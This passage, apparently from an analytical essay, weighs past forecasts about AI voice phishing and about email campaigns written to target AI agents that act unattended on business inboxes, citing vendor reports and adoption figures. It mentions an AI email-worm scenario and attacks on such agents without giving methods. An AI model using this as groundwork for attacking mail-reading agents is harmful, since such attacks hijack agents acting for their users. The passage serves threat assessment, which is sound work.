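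The 2025 prediction isn't due yet. Phone phishing overtook email phishing in Mandiant's investigations that year, which fits the part about voices, but Mandiant's figures don't show how many callers used AI.

Miessler's worm scenario is set earlier, because he thought most people might have AI connected to their inboxes by early 2027. That now looks too early for work email. Even if Copilot has 45 million paid seats, more than 90% of Microsoft's business seats lack it, and other assistants would have to fill a very large gap. Personal email could be further along, because an email provider can switch on an assistant for all its users at once.

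Google expected in April that attacks would soon grow, and the campaigns that Zscaler, Sublime and Barracuda reported over the next six months are some evidence for this. But more companies were looking for such attacks by then, so part of the increase may reflect more detection rather than more attacks.

The warnings from Schneier and Raghavan and from Willison, by contrast, are about why agents are vulnerable. They don't depend on criminals taking an interest by any particular year.

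Proofpoint and Sublime's researchers both expected attacks on agents to grow as agents became more common, so theirs are the forecasts that usage data can best test. Both have been about right so far. Perhaps one business mailbox in a hundred has an agent that can act unattended, and email security companies have found only a few campaigns written to target such agents. If that share becomes several times larger and the campaigns remain this rare, a lack of targets will no longer explain why criminals hold back.
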